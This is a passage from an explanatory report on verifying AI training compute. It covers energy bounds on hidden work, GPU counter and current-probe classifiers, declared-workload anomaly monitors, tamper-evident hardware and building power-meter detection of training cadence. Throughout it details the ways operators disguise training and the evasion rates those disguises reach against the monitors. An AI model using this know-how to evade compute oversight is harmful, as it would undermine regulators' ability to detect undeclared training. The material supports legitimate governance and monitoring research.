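Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period in its declared number format. Two limits apply to hidden work: its energy must fit within the uncertainty of the reading, and its operations must fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of the two:

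energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the fraction of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation uses. The term b allows for uncertainty about overhead, and γ is the speed of the format used for hidden work relative to the format used for declared work.

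For 16-bit declared work on an A100, the cost range is 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules. Dividing by 0.51, the lowest cost they found for a hidden operation, gives about 2.14. The overhead term is 0.26, and γ is 2. The limits meet when the declared work uses about 42% of capacity:

energy limit: 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

In the worst case, β is 1.16, so the energy reading cannot rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in its declared format over the whole period. Sites that declare themselves about half busy are the hardest to check, because a fully occupied chip has no spare capacity for hidden work and a nearly idle one has little declared work to explain the energy it used.

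The upper bound of 1.16 assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once. The researchers tested how much a real operator could hide by building pairs of runs that used the same energy, one honest and one with undeclared work. The undeclared work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without making the total look suspicious, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. If the hidden work must use 16-bit numbers, as Kimpson and colleagues think likely for frontier training, the upper bound falls to 0.66.

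Even these results assume more than a meter. The inspector must already have confirmed that the declared work took place, and in which number format. Further checks and assumptions reduce the bound, each building on those before it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| Power reading and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
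| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the model layers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was working throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed of the monitored chips, which inspectors have no deployable way to observe. Without that knowledge, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator would do. The third row, for example, is based on the energy used by two arrangements of a layer from one trained language model, and Kimpson and colleagues say that other useful work might use less energy.

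If a bound of 0.059 held across the 100,000-chip cluster, up to 5 × 10²³ FLOP of computation a day could still be hidden, or 10²⁵ in about 20 days. This is only an indication of scale, because the researchers tested individual chips and give no bound for a whole building. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power feed would include losses from cooling and power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty.

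A regulator can use an energy meter to check parts of the accounts, but not to replace them. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors outside the chips to count the hours the chips are active, which is easier than counting operations. If an operator reports that a hall stood idle for a week, the regulator can check that claim without knowing how much energy any operation uses.

### Is training computation still worth counting?

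Even if a regulator could account for every chip-hour, the total would be a weaker sign of a model's capability than it once was. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws in Europe and the United States assumed developers would improve their models mainly through ever larger pretraining runs. He pointed to reports of disappointing results from the latest runs, and to new reasoning models, which improve their answers by doing more computation when they respond. He acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit.

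**Reinforcement learning** is the easiest development to accommodate because it is part of the training run, so its computation belongs in the total. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on training after pretraining. They would also count the computation a model uses to produce attempts during training. The same formula applies to this stage, but a regulator that watched only for pretraining would miss part of the run.

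**Inference-time computation** does not count towards a training threshold. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, it is roughly interchangeable with training computation on hard reasoning tasks. Two models with the same training total could therefore perform quite differently, depending on how much computing their users can afford. Erben and colleagues argue that a rule for developers should leave this computation out because it happens after the developer has finished its work. That settles who is responsible, but extra computing at inference can still make a model more capable. Caputo would have regulators monitor inference computation as well. The chip-hour accounts would already contain the data, because they have to record what the chips were used for in every hour.

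**Distillation**, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is harder to catch with a computing threshold. The large model's training may have crossed the threshold, but the small model gains some of the same abilities in a run far below it. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which studied models of up to 14 billion parameters, notes that distillation at this size usually works better than reinforcement learning and costs much less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a variant in which a model learns from its own outputs and matches reinforcement learning on reasoning with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation.

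Adding a large model's computation to the total for a small model distilled from it would not be straightforward. Erben and colleagues advise against counting the computation used to generate reusable training data, partly because an auditor often can't tell which model wrote the data or how many drafts it discarded. They acknowledge, though, that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Either way, a regulator can use a threshold to identify the first developer to reach a capability through scale, but many developers who later copy that capability through distillation will stay below the threshold.

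**Algorithmic progress**, which yields more capability per FLOP, affects every threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) represents it with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

The researchers estimate k from families of models built with the same recipe, so that only the amount of computation differs. Increases in b over time then represent better methods. They excluded distilled models from the main analysis to capture the relationship in frontier models. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year.

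The models covered by a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time. They also become more numerous, since the computing used in the largest runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate models for their capabilities, so a smaller model that proved dangerous could still come under the same duties.

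This is a good answer if the purpose of the threshold is to find new capabilities where they first appear. Erben and colleagues concede that it would stop working if developers could greatly improve existing models with further training that used little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that this had happened on a significant scale. In their example, one technique used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original run's compute, to raise the average test score of a version of Llama 3.1 405B from 58.2 to 61.2. That is a small gain, but they warn that similar methods can substantially improve particular abilities, including ones relevant to severe risks.

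Another proposal is to check declarations against performance. If a model does unusually well for its reported computation, the regulator could investigate whether the developer understated the run. Algorithmic progress and distillation weaken this check too, because a developer that trained efficiently and one that underreported its computation would both appear to have an unusually good model for the computation declared.

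To track a fixed level of capability, a regulator would have to lower its threshold every year, and each cut would make the accounting harder. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. The 100,000-chip cluster could complete that run in under eight hours at 40% utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of that size over a month, the regulator would have to account for about 99% of the cluster's chip-hours.

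## What do chip counters and current probes reveal about the work being done?

Chip-hour accounts show how long the chips worked, but the operator reports what the work was. If it recorded a month of training as inference, the total hours would still be correct. Three studies from 2026 tested whether readings from the chips could expose such a false report. Their detectors identified ordinary training almost every time. Some disguised training was much harder to detect, and all the results depend on the readings being genuine.

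### The physical trace of a training step

Each training step has three phases. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, the backward pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and the update then adjusts the parameters. Inference needs only forward passes.

During training, the forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy with large multiplications. During the parameter update, the chip has to fetch each parameter from memory and write it back, but does only a little arithmetic on it. The arithmetic circuits therefore spend much of the time waiting, and the chip's current dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update makes training stand out more than the forward or backward pass does.

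The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove this difference, because changing the model's parameters requires the extra energy. The argument is sound, but a regulator could apply it directly only if it knew how much text the chip had processed, since an hour at a given power could be spent training on some text or running inference on three times as much.

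The type of load on a chip at a given moment doesn't reliably show whether the chip is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 awkward configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many calculations the chip performed for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the figure fell within the range for training. Detectors therefore have to look at how the readings change over time.

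### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's data-centre chips have built-in counters that operators already use for maintenance. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second. These measure the chip's power draw, its temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, and how much data passes to and from the host computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas the more detailed profiling tool in an earlier study made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

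The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre accelerator. They report 162 different workloads, although the categories in their table add up to 149. The workloads included training, inference with models of up to 671 billion parameters, and other heavy computing such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were attempts to disguise training as something else.

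The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It divides each recording into 30-second windows and calculates 166 summary figures for each, such as the average power and whether the power rises and falls at regular intervals. In the version intended for use, one forest separates AI work from other work, and a second separates AI training from inference. The second forest receives no absolute levels of power or memory use, so it cannot rely on how much power a particular chip tends to draw.

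The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Because a day contains 2,880 windows, a regulator could not treat every flag as an alarm.

A regulator will often have to monitor chips on which nobody has tested the classifier. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on a single model of data-centre GPU, it was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but when they trained it on a consumer model, it was often less than 50% accurate on a data-centre one. When they trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, it correctly classified at least 99.4% of undisguised work. A regulator therefore needs examples from a range of chips, but not from every model. The study covered only Nvidia chips, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

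In April 2026, Ansari could still write that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so two months later. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. How much disguised training it detected depended on what it had learned from:

| Examples used to train the classifier | Disguised training detected |
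|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 0% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Ordinary work and other disguises, but not the one in the test | 59% to 100%, with an average of 95% |
| The same, when the operator had studied an earlier copy of the classifier | 43% and 87% for the two families tested |
| Ordinary work and the disguise in the test | 100% |

A new disguise can work until the regulator has an example of it. An operator with a copy of the classifier has a larger advantage. The most successful disguise made with such a copy escaped detection 94% of the time before the classifier was retrained. A regulator would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it regularly, as companies do with software that detects fraud or viruses.

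The weakest results all came from training on a single GPU, which matters little for frontier models. On machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when it had not seen the disguise before. Chips that train a model together also exchange data in a regular pattern, which gives the classifier another signal that the operator would have to hide. But frontier training uses thousands of such machines, and the largest model that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect training to remain distinctive in larger clusters, but have not tested this.

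### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp took their readings from outside the chip, using a Rogowski coil clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The coil is a flexible loop that senses changes in electric current from the magnetic field they produce. It measured the current about ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. The probe gives only one kind of reading, but far more often than the counters do.

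The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. These covered 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Two random forests in sequence, much like those in the counter study, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 55% of the time. They tested the classifier on models absent from its training examples, so it had not simply memorised each model's electrical pattern.

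The very high sampling rate was unnecessary. Almost all the useful variation in current was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256. A regulator could probably use cheaper equipment that produces much less data.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, and between 48% and 88% under the other, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip during the parameter update raised this to at least 98%, but it also caused some additional false alarms on new recordings.

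The hardest case was a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that changes only a small share of the parameters. This kind of training also produced the 43% result in the counter study. It limits what the developer can change, so it is a poor substitute for a large pretraining run, but it could still matter to a regulator that had ordered a halt to all further training of a particular model.

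Disguising a training run also slows it. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise reduced the amount of text a chip could train on per second by 28% to 69%, depending on the model and the disguise. At those rates, a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days, or need up to about three times as many chips to finish on time. An operator might accept this to avoid a ban, but the extra chip-hours would also have to appear somewhere in its accounts.

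These results come from one chip in a laboratory, and the inference was simpler than in a real service because the models processed batches of text without generating answers. Neither this study nor the counter study reports a test on reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the chip does inference while the model generates attempts, so a detector would presumably have to catch the weight updates in between.

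### Learning only the declared work

The classifiers in both studies learned to recognise training from labelled examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything that differs from it. The regulator doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training, because hidden training passes only if it closely resembles the declared work.

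Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with the same type of probe and chip. The declared work was a language model reading prompts, the same model generating answers, and the chip sitting idle. A program learned the normal pattern from recordings of this work, then scored every later five-second window for how unusual it was. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold so that 5% of their windows exceeded it.

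The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1% of idle ones. Kimpson then ran it continuously, with an alarm that sounded whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

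The monitor Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes, though so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters (Llama 3.1 405B is about 2,400 times larger), and Kimpson did not test the light fine-tuning that was hardest to detect in the other two studies. One hidden run scored only just above the threshold, so an operator that adapted its disguise to the monitor might evade detection more often than these results suggest.

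The recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference, must be complete and honest. If they leave out a declared activity, the mistake is usually obvious. For example, when Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

Some errors produce no such warning. In one test, the program learned its normal pattern without any idle recordings, but Kimpson included some when setting the threshold. The idle recordings scored as highly unusual and pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. A small amount of undeclared training in the reference could have a similar effect.

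Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the reference recordings, so that the operator cannot train during them, and spread the recordings over several days. When the reference came from about four minutes on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also occasionally run known training on the chip to check that the monitor responds. This check would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But ordinary training is fairly easy to detect, and a monitor that passes the check can still miss training that more closely resembles the declared work.

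An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is doing undeclared work. The alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared tasks unrelated to AI, and the monitor also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so changed nothing. A classifier is more specific, but may be wrong in a new setting. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings. One caught all three runs of a particular kind of hidden training, but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt reading, but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. Both studies used the same type of chip, although the sampling rate and some other details differed. A classifier's score of 97% in one laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its performance on an operator's own mix of work.

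For a national regulator that can make operators declare their workloads, checking against those declarations looks more promising. This would be most practical at a site that runs a few stable services. At a cloud data centre with hundreds of customers, the method would need a reference for every kind of work they do, and Kimpson did not test how well it works as the number of references grows.

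### Who controls the readings?

Software on the host computer reads the counters, so whoever controls that computer could report false values. A customer that rents chips normally controls its own programs but not the host computer, so readings from an independent compute provider deserve considerable weight. When the developer owns the data centre, better classifiers would not help, because the developer supplies the readings they analyse.

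Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three hardware protections. The monitoring program must get its values from a source the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a secret key, and the signature must show that they are new, so nobody can substitute other readings or reuse old ones. The hardware must also check that the monitoring program is the approved version.

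A regulator's own probe avoids these problems because its readings don't pass through the operator's software. To change those readings, the operator has to change what the chip does, which reduces the chip's output. But somebody has to install the probe inside the operator's building and make sure nobody interferes with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

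Inspectors could not put a probe on each of 100,000 chips, but they might not need to. Suppose a hidden run occupies 10,000 of them. If inspectors choose 50 chips at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the run is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

This holds only if the operator cannot keep the run off the chips with probes, so inspectors would have to choose which chips to probe without notice and move the probes from time to time. One probe might cover several chips, but Kimpson did not test this. Meters for a whole building need far less equipment, but they mix the signals of every chip inside.

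*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes tests that would give statistical evidence of how a chip is being used without relying on its counters, its firmware or current probes. The regulator would give the chip tasks and measure how it performs, including how quickly it completes calculations and whether data is really in its own memory. The paper presents these tests as a complement to future accountability mechanisms, so they are better suited to checking other evidence than to replacing it.

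### Reporting hardware that shows tampering

The protections that Rahman and Tajdari require would have to be built into the chip or placed next to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computation a training run used and which chips were connected for it, in a form that an outsider could verify. A developer could prove these facts without handing over its model or data.

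*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives a more detailed design, in which a sealed enclosure contains the AI chip and a small second processor that signs and encrypts the information leaving the enclosure. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the system erases the secret signing key. The chip can then no longer produce a valid report, so the regulator learns that something has happened even if it cannot tell what. The system could also disable the chip permanently.

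No enclosure will withstand every attack. Ansari argues that it only needs to make cheating cost more than compliance and leave evidence of any break-in, which is the standard that international nuclear inspectors work to. A company trying to escape a reporting duty would mostly attack the software, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with this, such as allowing a chip to start only with signed firmware. A state might open individual chips in a specialist laboratory, but it could not open thousands that way. The hardware requirements are therefore less demanding for a national regulator dealing with companies than for a treaty.

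NVIDIA already offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects power, temperature and utilisation readings from large numbers of its data-centre chips. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service can also use a digital signature to verify that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. This check is not available on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. A program on the customer's own computer collects the power and utilisation readings, and NVIDIA does not describe any signatures for them. Customers choose whether to use the service and install it themselves.

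Existing security features protect one company's data from others that share the same machines. However, makers of commercial accelerators also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against highly capable attackers. Excluding them is reasonable when the chip's owner wants it to be secure, but here the owner may be the one cheating. The standard advises buyers to approach chip makers while they are still designing the architecture, because new security features take years to develop.

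*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips, including the time needed to replace the old ones. Ansari cites a longer estimate of up to eight years in all. Ansari also found no working prototype of the on-chip meters that would count operations for a regulator.

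Operators can add outside sensors to chips they already own, but these sensors are not ready for routine use either. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures.

Until such hardware arrives, Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate. Regulators could strengthen this by checking a sample of the counters against an outside meter. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer, using an ordinary smart plug as the meter. When the work was not disguised, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the chip's counter reported, so the counter tracked the chip's power accurately.

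The plug also picked up activity that the counters missed. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor busy and raised the power used by everything except the GPU from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200. If an operator sent false readings, an inspector with a meter could find a similar mismatch between reported and actual power use.

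## Can a power meter at the building detect training?

A current probe covers one chip, or perhaps a few, while a meter on the building's electricity supply covers every chip inside. The operator cannot falsify the meter's readings if the regulator owns and seals it. But the meter measures only the building's total power, which includes cooling, storage and every job running at the time. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a large training run is still recognisable in that total. They could almost always recognise it in simulations, provided the run dominated the site and the operator did nothing to hide it.

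### Why training has a rhythm

Chips that train a model together have to combine their results in every step so that they all continue from the same parameters. Their power falls during each exchange, which produces the iteration cadence. Kimpson and colleagues used the model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In that model, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, or 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz).

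Because the chips work in step, their power swings add up instead of cancelling out, so the building's total power draw also rises and falls with each training iteration. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A cycle that repeats once a second produces a tall, narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line.

Power draw drifts during a real training run. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut the speed by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift the speed by another 1% to 2%.

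Inference produces no such line. Prompts arrive at irregular times, and the servers add new requests and remove finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. In the simulated data, power fluctuated more during inference than during training, but the fluctuations were spread across many frequencies. A regulator should therefore look for a rhythm, not just large swings.

### How the detector follows the line

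Engineers developed this kind of detector for passive sonar, where they also had to follow a tone whose pitch drifts. Kimpson and colleagues apply it to five-minute recordings. A program cuts each recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For every frame it calculates the spectrum between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, in 23 bins that are each 0.0625 Hz wide. It then compares each bin with the others in the same frame:

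L(k, j) = ln(power in bin k of frame j ÷ median power of the bins in frame j)

L is 0 for a bin with the median power and 2.3 for a bin with ten times the median. Because each frame has its own median, a gradual rise in the building's power does not show up as a line.

The program next searches for the best path, which consists of one bin from each frame. The score of the recording is:

V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

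N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's bin number in frame j. The first sum adds up L along the path. The second adds up how many bins the path moves between consecutive frames, and λ is the penalty for each bin of movement, which the researchers set to 1. "Max" means the program takes the path with the highest result. The penalty lets the path follow a drifting line but stops it from jumping between unrelated peaks.

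For example, suppose a line has ten times the median power in all 36 frames and moves by one bin on six occasions. Its score is:

V = (36 × 2.3 − 6 × 1) ÷ 36 ≈ 2.1

Every recording has a best path, even if the path only connects random fluctuations. One recording of simulated inference scored 0.73. The program reports training when V exceeds a threshold of about 0.91, chosen so that about 1% of inference recordings score higher.

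### Detection rates and the minimum meter

Each simulated site had one main job, either training or inference, that used 90% of the peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Every site therefore ran some training, and the detector had to identify the sites with a large training run.

Kimpson and colleagues tested six levels of drift, with 200 recordings of each kind at every level. The detector found all the large runs when the drift was zero or moderate, and 96% of them when it was greatest. A simpler test, which looks for a line at a fixed frequency, found 98% of steady runs but only 59% once the cadence drifted by about 0.1 Hz. The 1% false-alarm rate is approximate because it is based on just 2 of 200 inference recordings exceeding the threshold.

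The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the meter sampled a 1 Hz rhythm at the same point in every cycle and the readings hardly changed. Averaging each reading over a full second cancelled out the high and low phases, and detection fell to 32%.

Two readings a second is the minimum, and it is enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes. A meter with a sharp filter needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

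### What utilities and grid operators record

Ordinary utility data are far too coarse to show a 1 Hz rhythm in power use. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that utilities compare planned and actual power use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Even a 5-minute interval covers about 300 cycles of that rhythm.

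Grid operators have a faster instrument, the phasor measurement unit (PMU), which takes time-stamped readings of voltage and current, often 30 times a second. *PMU Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) explains that the standard for one class of PMU requires accuracy for oscillations up to 2 Hz, and that accuracy deteriorates at higher frequencies. Each reading typically covers 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which is 6 to 12 cycles on a 60 Hz grid. A PMU therefore meets both conditions for detecting a rhythm near 1 Hz.

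| Type of record | How often it measures power | Could it show the iteration cadence? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility scheduling data | Every 5 to 15 minutes | No |
| PMU | Often 30 times a second | Yes, if it measures the site's own supply |
| Fault recorder | Thousands of times a second | Only if something triggers the recording |

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, nevertheless wants better instruments. In *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, Zhang and Rose (2026) suggest PMUs that take more than 30 readings a second and extra triggers for fault recorders. They are concerned about much faster oscillations, which can damage generators. A regulator that only wants to find the iteration cadence could use the slower PMUs.

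However, a PMU elsewhere on the grid records many customers at once. A draft standard from NERC, the body that writes North American grid reliability standards, would put suitable instruments at the computing sites themselves. It would cover sites of 50 MW or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). The owner of a site's main transformer would have to install fault recorders and dynamic disturbance recorders, synchronise their clocks and supply the data on request. NERC scheduled the first ballot for September 2026. The US federal energy regulator had ordered it to file standards for such sites by the end of the year.

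The standard is meant to prevent blackouts, so its recordings may not suit an AI regulator. The regulator would need continuous data, because a training run can go on for weeks without causing a fault. It would also have to check who owns the transformer, because a developer that owns the transformer also controls the recorder.

### When the operator tries to hide a run

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise the cadence at various strengths, for a total of 46 cases. The detector still found at least 95% of the runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise, a variant they tested separately, escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows.

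A regulator can watch for much longer than five minutes, though. To combine the windows, the researchers compare each score with those of 5,000 windows of simulated inference. If p is roughly the share of inference windows that scored at least as high, the window counts as evidence of strength e:

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A score that only 1% of inference windows reach gives an e of 5, while a typical inference window gives about 0.7. The program multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with an e of 5 would trigger an alarm, whereas ordinary inference lowers the product. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site stays below 0.1%, however long the regulator watches. In simulation, the program raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 days of innocent operation.

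With this method, the detector caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would hardly have helped, because 25 of the 26 runs (out of 200) still undetected after a day produced no evidence that would build up over time.

The disguise also made training less efficient. In a small experiment, a model needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise. If the 93% figure also held for a frontier model, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples about 56 days instead of 29, and the extra chip-hours would have to appear in the cluster's accounts. But the experimental model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra computation needed at frontier scale could be quite different. There could also be a more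 efficient disguise that the researchers did not think of.

### How the simulation compares with real power data

All of these detection rates come from simulated power data. The researchers based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they devised the inference part themselves and had no real traces to check it against. This affects the false-alarm rate, because the threshold depends on what power use looks like during inference without training. A regulator would have to reset the threshold for each site, using recordings from periods when it knew no large training run was taking place.

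The main published recordings of large training jobs confirm the rhythm. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large job on racks of H100 chips, and most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They report that swings repeat at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, or 0.1 to 1 Hz.

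The detector searches only above 0.3 Hz, so it might miss some real runs, such as one with five-second steps, whose main line is at 0.2 Hz. A regulator could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.1 Hz, a frame has to last 160 seconds to contain as many cycles as a 16-second frame does at 1 Hz, and 36 such frames take about 50 minutes, which is short compared with a run that lasts for weeks. But other slow changes in the building's power, such as those from cooling equipment, might then interfere more.

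In another respect, the simulation may be too pessimistic. It assumes that power drops by about 30% when the chips switch from computing to exchanging data, but *EasyRider* (2026) describes an almost instantaneous drop of 80% on an H100. A deeper drop would make the line stronger. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes that training loads can have a second, faster rhythm of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase, which the detector does not use.

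In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) published power recordings of H100 chips, taken ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference. That is often enough to test the detector, and the inference recordings would be especially useful for checking the weakest part of the simulation. However, the recordings cover at most 16 servers with four chips each and come from the chips' own sensors. The study's figures for whole buildings come from a model.

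Measurements of a single chip are an even poorer guide. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of one A100 by only about 0.4%, because a chip that trains alone has no other chips to wait for. A recording from the meter of a real data centre, made while inspectors knew which jobs were running, would settle the question. The researchers plan such a study but do not yet have the equipment.

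### Other loads with a rhythm

Loads other than training can also produce a line in the spectrum. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. Three detection methods, each combining several features of the power trace, misclassified each load as training in at least 97% of recordings.

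Better analysis of a building's power trace cannot distinguish two jobs that produce the same trace. Recording the power more often would not help either if the two jobs follow the same schedule.

At a site that has declared inference, the hardest workloads to distinguish from training are probably other kinds of inference. A company might evaluate a model on a large batch of questions, with many servers starting and finishing together. Servers that only read prompts can run in a regular cycle under constant load. A permitted fine-tuning job also has a regular cycle, and the detector cannot measure the job's size.

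Power controllers are less of a concern. One A100's power management produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, which is within the range the detector searches. But controllers on different chips are not synchronised, so their combined power swing should grow only with the square root of the number of chips. Across 10,000 chips, it would be about 100 times as large as on one chip, while the swing from a synchronised training run would be 10,000 times as large.

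In 2024, a data centre in Texas had a strong rhythm in its power draw. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) reports that the site produced swings of about 40 MW in July and about 50 MW in October, when they repeated about 23 times a second. CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of a professional body for grid engineers, adds that the site was drawing more than 300 MW when ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, observed swings in September. The agenda for ERCOT's *LFLTF Meeting* (2025) lists the case as a "Crypto Data Center Oscillation Event", so the rhythm apparently came from a site that mined cryptocurrency.

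A frequency of 23 Hz is far above the detector's range, but a poor meter could make it appear to be within range. If a meter takes exactly two readings a second, without averaging or filtering, successive readings fall at alternately high and low points of the 23 Hz swing, and the record shows a false 1 Hz rhythm. A regulator should therefore buy a meter that takes readings faster than the minimum rate and filters out frequencies too high for it to record correctly.

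Inspectors could also keep a list of the known periodic loads at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their own instruments. The list would reduce false alarms, but a detector that ignored every frequency on it would miss a training run at one of those frequencies.

### Smoothing for the benefit of the grid

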